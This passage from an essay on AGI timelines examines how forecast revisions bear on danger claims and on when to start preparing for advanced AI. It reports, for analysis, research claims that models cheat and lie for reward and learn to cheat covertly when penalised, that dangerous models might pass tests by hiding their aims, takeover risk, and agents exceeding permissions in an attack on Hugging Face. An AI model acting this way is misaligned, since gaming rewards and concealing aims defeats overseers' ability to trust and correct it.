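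Forecasts that assume no slowdown are more informative about technology but harder to check. If governments halted development for five years, a forecast for 2027 would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. If companies only took more care, both sides could argue for years about whether that counted as a slowdown. Forecasters could prevent this by saying in advance what sort of slowdown would matter and how many months they would allow for it.

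### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project has publicly changed its dates several times since it published *AI 2027*, so it is a good example of what happens to a danger claim when its date moves. It forecasts several milestones, including an automated coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

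| When | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

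The December forecast drew attention as a retreat. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had pushed back its "doom timeline" by about three years and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said at the time that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than in the scenario.

*AI 2027* always showed AGI arriving earlier than its authors' median forecasts. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note describing 2027 as their mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a smaller one, and still think AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2029. That forecaster would not be especially surprised if 2027 passed without AGI. In the formula, P(S) for the end of 2027 would be well below 50%, so even a strong link between danger and date would change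 D only modestly.

After pushing their dates back, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought them forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They did so because METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed, and because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, had impressed Kokotajlo. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that events had been moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its two new methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, gave much the same dates for an automated coder as its original method. Kokotajlo took this agreement as some reason for more confidence.

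Less than three months later the group changed its mind again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, so it moved earlier by about as much as the "doom timeline" had moved later in December.

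Their main reason was a report that METR had released five days earlier. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before on kinds of task that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also plotted the test scores of every model the company had built and found that the trend became about twice as steep around October 2025. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

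Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which would put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. The similar dates from the three methods were therefore weaker support than they had seemed. The November post also uses several methods, most of which point to 2027. But they draw on much of the same evidence from inside Anthropic, so they could all be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

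Outsiders can't check the evidence that METR found most convincing, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). One sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that the report was missing too much, and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought a good plan should work whether or not the crucial events happened that year.

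### Whether the danger estimates moved too

The authors have moved their dates back and forth by years, but there is much less sign that they have changed their estimates of danger. In an interview in the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe on the present course at about 70% and the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *Don't misread what the 70% means* that the 70% was for things going horribly wrong, which is broader than human extinction.

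In June 2024 Kokotajlo had given The New York Times the same figure, 70%, for the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, along with a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. If we ignore the difference between AGI and superintelligence, his expected date had slipped by about two years, but his estimate of danger hadn't changed. This would make sense if he thought a two-year delay mattered little. The delay may also have made him less worried while other things made him more worried, or he may simply have kept a round number.

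But his group's argument implies that earlier is worse. The November post says that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China would probably be able to steal the recipe for training one. Anyone who accepts this should have become somewhat more worried about AGI itself in November and somewhat less worried the previous December.

A large change in expected timing need not change the overall danger much. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of being catastrophic if it arrives by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance if it arrives later. If the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 rises from 20% to 60%, the overall probability of catastrophe rises only from 32% to 36%. But the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and is catastrophic triples, from 8% to 24%. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures might think the forecaster now considered AI far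 more dangerous.

Much of the alarm in November 2026 was about near-term risk. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Christiano, speaking for himself, told an audience there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that most people who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely to be a few years away.

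Christiano's reasons for thinking AI dangerous don't depend on those dates. In a set of three lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His case rests on how training works. Developers reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

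In a debate later that month, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, disagreed about dates and about danger for separate reasons (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this difference wasn't huge and that the world needs a sensible plan in either case. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's models are mostly nice. If 2029 began without the explosion, Erdil would have been closer on the date, but that would do little to show who was right about how the AIs would treat people.

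### Can anything count against the danger claim?

One could object that if the claim "AGI would be catastrophic" can survive every missed date, perhaps nothing could count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, which a warning does not seem to do if its date can always be postponed.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people in the rationalist community should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Many warnings about AI began in that community, and the post's author had been part of it since 2011. The author compares the proposal to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level, so that the owner can't keep finding reasons to hold on.

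The author accepts that AI poses a real problem but suspects that some of the fear comes from people who express old emotional pain as dread about the world and have that dread confirmed by others who feel the same. Such a group would find the situation increasingly desperate whatever was happening. If *AI 2027* doesn't come true, the author expects that its defenders could excuse the failure by saying that the warning went viral and prevented the outcome. The post asks people to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if the prediction had prevented itself, and what they would expect if fear had distorted it.

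A reader replied that 2028 is a poor date for the test. Most people the reader knew who expected AGI fairly early put it around 2032 to 2037, so they didn't expect anything terrible by 2028 either. The reader is right about this. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and thinks early AGI is ten percentage points more dangerous than late AGI. By the formula, if 2028 passed without AGI, their estimate of the danger would fall by only two points.

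The proposal works better as a check on a community's habits than as a test of whether AGI is dangerous. A group that has been saying for twenty years that the end is close ought to set a time for asking whether it is fooling itself, and a date written down in advance is hard to explain away. But the proposal's condition is a problem, because late 2026 already feels very different from mid-2025 after the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses and the METR report. The author predicted more signs of direness by 2028 than of actual doom, which could easily happen whether fear is feeding on itself or the danger is growing. The author admits that the theory about buried pain is also hard to test.

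Better tests would examine the premises of the danger argument, and researchers could run them before AGI arrives. The premise that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals would look weaker if more capable models cheated less, and if penalties ended their cheating instead of hiding it. Researchers could check whether penalties hide cheating by training some models to cheat in secret and asking a separate team to find them. The premise that people won't correct mistakes in time would look weaker if companies began to catch incidents within hours, without outside help, and could show that their fixes had worked. A new METR measurement showing that AI's contribution to research had stopped growing would count against a fast takeoff.

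Such tests should address the broad claim rather than a particular story. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous AI comes to pursue things like resources and survival for their own sake. Lifland told AXRP that the authors gave this perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right, because an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict. An AI with some other unwanted goal would refute the story but not the danger claim, which again illustrates Duhem's point. Since critics can't do much to weaken the danger claim by attacking the story's details, defenders should give them a general claim that evidence could weaken.

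Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by writers who have spent much of their careers questioning apocalyptic claims about the environment, similarly asks for the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind the percentages. It finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without it. The writers and their opponents can both use behavioural tests, because counting how often agents exceed their permissions doesn't require deciding whether the agents have a will.

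Good behaviour in tests is some evidence against the danger claim, though it is weaker evidence if, as a believer may object, a dangerous AI might behave well to avoid getting caught. Suppose D is at 35%, and researchers run a test that models would pass 95% of the time if the danger claim is false and 60% of the time if it is true, with some of them passing by hiding their aims. A pass then lowers D to about 25%, a drop twice as large as the one the missed date produced in the forecaster's first case. A failure raises D to about 81%.

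If the believer instead thinks that models are equally likely to pass whether or not the danger claim is true, neither a pass nor a failure would change anything. So people who treat the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AGI would be dangerous have to accept that D would have been at least a little lower if the agents had kept to the rules.

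## Whether a danger without a date calls for action now

Someone can be convinced that AGI would be dangerous and still not know when to start acting on it. A house on a floodplain is at risk whether the next flood comes this winter or in 2150, but the owner has to decide whether to pay for a wall this year. Concluding that we should act now takes two further premises. The first is that AGI might arrive soon, or that preparing for it takes so long that we must start now even if it arrives much later. The second is that acting now would help.

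### Mars and the asteroid

In 2015, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known argument against working on the problem now. In an interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, with people dying there, but he said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

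Put this way, the comparison is compatible with the danger being real, since people dying on Mars would be a real problem. It relies on the claims that the problem is far off and that nobody yet knows how to work on it. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that adds a third claim, that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng said at a conference in March 2016 that he didn't mind other people starting committees to study the question, as long as he didn't have to join one. But in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that the fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom" when they should be worrying about lost jobs. In the same answer, he wrote that everyone in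 his field hoped for a breakthrough and nobody could predict when one would come. If so, it's hard to see how he could be confident that there would be plenty of time.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answered Ng by arguing that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

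Russell also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He suggested that AI development is more like a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe. This is a good reply to the idea that the danger is far-fetched, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will arrive soon. If the rockets were leaving in 2400, the planners could reasonably leave the air supply until later.

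### How far AI resembles an asteroid

Russell's astronomers know that the asteroid will hit and when, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and people disagree about whether it would do any harm. But in both cases nobody knows how long a solution would take, which is the feature that matters most to Russell's argument.

Engineers have a fair idea of how to stop a modest asteroid, but not a really big one. doc.surf's *Asteroid impact avoidance* describes a first successful deflection and cites 2013 testimony to Congress that NASA would need at least five years to prepare an interception. Scientific American warned in 2026 that people would be powerless against an asteroid many miles wide, though they might well see it coming.

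Starting early also makes an asteroid easier to deflect. Ignoring the complications of orbits, changing its speed by two centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. A year before impact, the same shift would take a push ten times as strong. Some AI policies may also be easier to introduce early, before the industry has grown rich and powerful. Technical research may instead get easier with time, because researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous one.

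A reader of computer scientist Aaronson's blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complained that warnings like the book's leave out future tools for controlling AI. He compared them to predicting an asteroid strike in a hundred years while assuming that nobody will get better at deflecting asteroids. He's right that the tools will probably improve. But better rockets don't make the asteroid bigger, whereas the advances that give safety researchers better tools also make AI more capable and so potentially more dangerous.

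People are building AI, so they could slow down or stop, an option they don't have with an asteroid. They may give up a lot by doing so, because AI, unlike an asteroid, has benefits.

A real asteroid, 1950 DA, suits Ng's argument better. Scientific American's *Avoiding the Impact* reported that astronomers announced in 2002 that this asteroid, two thirds of a mile wide, would come close to Earth in 2880. It makes sense to keep tracking it, but hardly anyone would launch a mission against it this decade. If evil AI is hundreds of years away, as Ng thought, then 2880 is a fairer comparison than 2069. Russell's reply shows that a danger fifty years away can call for action, but deciding whether to act still requires some view about the date.

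### A rule for when to start

A simple rule is to start preparing when the expected time until AGI arrives, minus a margin for error, is no longer than the time preparation needs. If preparation takes 20 years, for example, it should start once AGI is expected within 20 years plus the margin.

| AGI expected in | With no margin | With a ten-year margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Start now, already 10 years late | Start now, already 20 years late |
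| 30 years | Wait 10 years | Start now |
| 60 years | Wait 40 years | Wait 30 years |

All three rows could describe the same danger, but the advice differs because the dates differ. In the middle row, the advice depends entirely on how much margin for error someone leaves. How long preparation takes matters just as much. If preparation took 50 years, even someone who expected AGI in 60 years would have to start now to keep the ten-year margin.

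In the first row, starting now leaves time for only half the preparation. Starting now is still worthwhile if half the work removes some of the risk. If the work is useless until it is complete, starting now achieves nothing unless people also speed up the work or delay AGI.

The rule can go badly wrong if someone applies it to an average date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 10 years and a 90% chance that it arrives in 60. The average is 55 years, so with a ten-year margin, preparation under the rule would start in 25 years. If AGI arrived at the earlier date, it would come 15 years before anybody started preparing. The margin has to cover this early possibility, which here means planning for arrival in 10 years rather than 55.

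Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of killing everyone if nobody has prepared, and ten years of work would lower this to 20%. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that AGI comes early. Starting now would reduce the risk by ten percentage points in that case, or one point overall. With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80 million lives. Even if this estimate were a hundred times too high, starting now would still be equivalent to saving 800,000 lives.

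A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that even if 76% of experts think current methods are unlikely to lead to AGI, most of them could still give those methods a 10% chance of doing so. The commenter thinks that is more than enough to justify a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. But it would take much more than this to justify shutting down an industry.

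### Whether a lifetime is precise enough

One blogger argued in November 2025 that dates distract from the danger. On this view, it matters only that superintelligence comes within your lifetime, whether in five years or in twenty. The risks are "completely independent" of whether it arrives in the present boom or after another slump. Nobody knows how to make something smarter than people without endangering them, and researchers can start working on that problem today.

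If "completely independent" means that the conditional risk, r(t), is the same whenever superintelligence arrives, the claim is hard to reconcile with the call to start research today, which is meant to make a later superintelligence safer. The argument also has a deadline, because "your lifetime" meant before about 2080. That date is much easier to defend than 2027, and it is close enough that the rule still supports starting now if preparation might take several decades. The blogger also allowed that the people who matter might include all future humans. Including them would remove the deadline, but also the reason to start this year rather than in 2100.

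People who agreed with the blogger about the stakes replied that the arrival date determines which work is worth doing. If superintelligence is far enough off, for example, it might be best to find ways of raising human intelligence first and let smarter people solve alignment, but that plan would be hopeless if superintelligence arrived in 2030. The blogger conceded that technical researchers need more exact dates, and said "in your lifetime" was mainly meant to persuade people who stop listening when they hear "in five years".

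Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that more exact dates would change less than people expect. He accepts that a person should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred. Within a more reasonable range, he thinks most of the useful actions are the same: assess the risks of present systems properly, get competent people into companies and governments, start serious regulation, and do basic safety research. From 2020 to 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that language and image models would improve a lot, but he says this didn't help them prepare very much, and they still had to examine each system when it appeared.

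He also cites David Collingridge's dilemma about governing technology. People who act early don't know enough, but if they wait, the technology becomes hard to change. Collingridge proposed acting in reversible steps.

A safety researcher who replied to Brundage agreed with much of this but said that dates would change their own work a good deal. With five years left, they would scale up the best existing methods despite their faults. With ten, they would look for new concepts, and with twenty they would train other people and clarify the problem. They added that the ratio between two timelines matters more than the number of years separating them, so the difference between five and ten years matters much more than the difference between 20 and 25. Another commenter pointed out that dates also affect budgets. If a project pays off only when AGI arrives within ten years, twice the chance of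 that justifies spending twice as much on the project.

Brundage is probably right about governments and companies, which can take most of the steps he lists without a forecast. He is less convincing about individual researchers, who have to choose between projects. Neither side disputes that AGI is close enough to be worth preparing for, so their disagreement doesn't support waiting.

### Chappell's one per cent

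In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell tries to justify action with minimal assumptions. He starts from the claim that people will develop superintelligence sooner or later. He argues that nobody can be confident that this is more than a decade away or that humanity would survive it, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years. He thinks even a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is a credible near-term risk that people shouldn't neglect. He concludes in the subtitle that "high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research."

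He deliberately keeps both assumptions weak, so his argument doesn't require AGI to be likely soon or superintelligence to be probably fatal. If the chance of arrival is 1% and the chance that it kills everyone is 10%, the risk over the decade is one in a thousand. That is about ten times the rate implied by Ord's estimate for nuclear war, which was one in a thousand over a century.

A critic replied that 1% was far too high, because superintelligence has a tiny chance of arriving in any given decade. Chappell answered that its arrival is much more likely in a decade that has already had extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The critic pointed to the 1840s, when Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer seemed to be advancing very fast, but nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another hundred years. The example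 is a fair warning against extrapolating, but someone in the 1840s could have been 99% sure of a long delay and still have accepted Chappell's premise.

The critic's better objection was that even if there is a real 1% chance of disaster, nobody can do research on the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This is also Ng's second claim, and Chappell needs to answer it, because a small chance of disaster is a reason to spend money only if the money can do some good.

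Others doubt that anyone can put numbers on this at all. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wonders whether there's any point in paying into a pension, and puts the forecasts to Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction. One group of forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200, and another gave a 0.38% chance that it will cause extinction by 2100. Véliz concludes that "we are clueless" and that such forecasts do more harm than good. The two figures have different deadlines and describe different outcomes, so they contradict each other less than she suggests. And cluelessness about the date is nearly all that Chappell's argument requires, because someone who is clueless can't rule out the next ten years. It does make it very hard to say how much anyone should spend. (A 10% chance of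 dying by 2030 would still leave a 90% chance of needing the pension.)

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting comes from the history of AI safety. Another reader of Aaronson's blog claimed that nobody achieved anything significant with a ten-year head start on aligning AI, because most useful work requires an AI to work on. Aaronson largely agreed. In 2008 he had asked people in Yudkowsky's circle what exactly they wanted him to do, and he still thinks that was the right question. If AGI turns out to need a different design from current systems, today's researchers could be in the same position, depending on how much of their work carries over.

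Early warnings may even have done harm. Aaronson thinks Yudkowsky drew wealthy technologists' attention to AGI, and that this played a direct part in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes a similar charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* and expects campaigners to speed AI up again. In a LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter replied that people who want to buy time mostly want it for technical research, where progress accumulates over any period. Another doubted that even 100 years would be enough. Under the simple rule, that person should start at once whatever the date, but they have less reason than most to expect this to help.

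Others expect developers to make AI safe along the way. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* says "We make tech safe as we build it", because nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often. That works when the buyer suffers the failure and the manufacturer can try again. But AI failures can harm people who aren't buyers, as Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the July attack, and nobody could try again after losing control of AI for good.

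Restrictions also do far more harm than research if they come too early, because a ban imposed thirty years too soon deprives people of decades of better medicine and cheaper services, while a safety paper written that early wastes only a few salaries. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng stressed these benefits and called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". The second point is about the danger itself, so unlike the Mars comparison it doesn't depend on advanced AI being far off.

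The case for waiting was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Researchers now have systems to study, and Aaronson says that today's requests, such as transparency rules and more alignment research, are straightforward. The wrong-design argument is still a reason not to prepare only for language models, but it is a weak reason not to train inspectors or require companies to report incidents, because both would be useful with almost any design.

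Preparation consists of jobs that take different amounts of time, so the rule works better when applied to each job separately. If a treaty with inspections takes 15 years to negotiate and a company can write a testing procedure in six months, someone who expects AGI in 20 years and wants a five-year margin should start on the treaty now but can write the procedure later. Costly restrictions can wait for stronger evidence if governments can impose them quickly, which requires having laws and inspectors ready beforehand.

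Waiting to work on alignment makes sense only if people start when the time comes. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Kokotajlo quoted an old complaint by Alexander that people used to say alignment could wait until real AIs existed and the companies making them could do the hard work. Alexander wrote that when a real AI arrived, its maker used "the dumbest possible short-term strategy" and had no incentive to change it until it failed.
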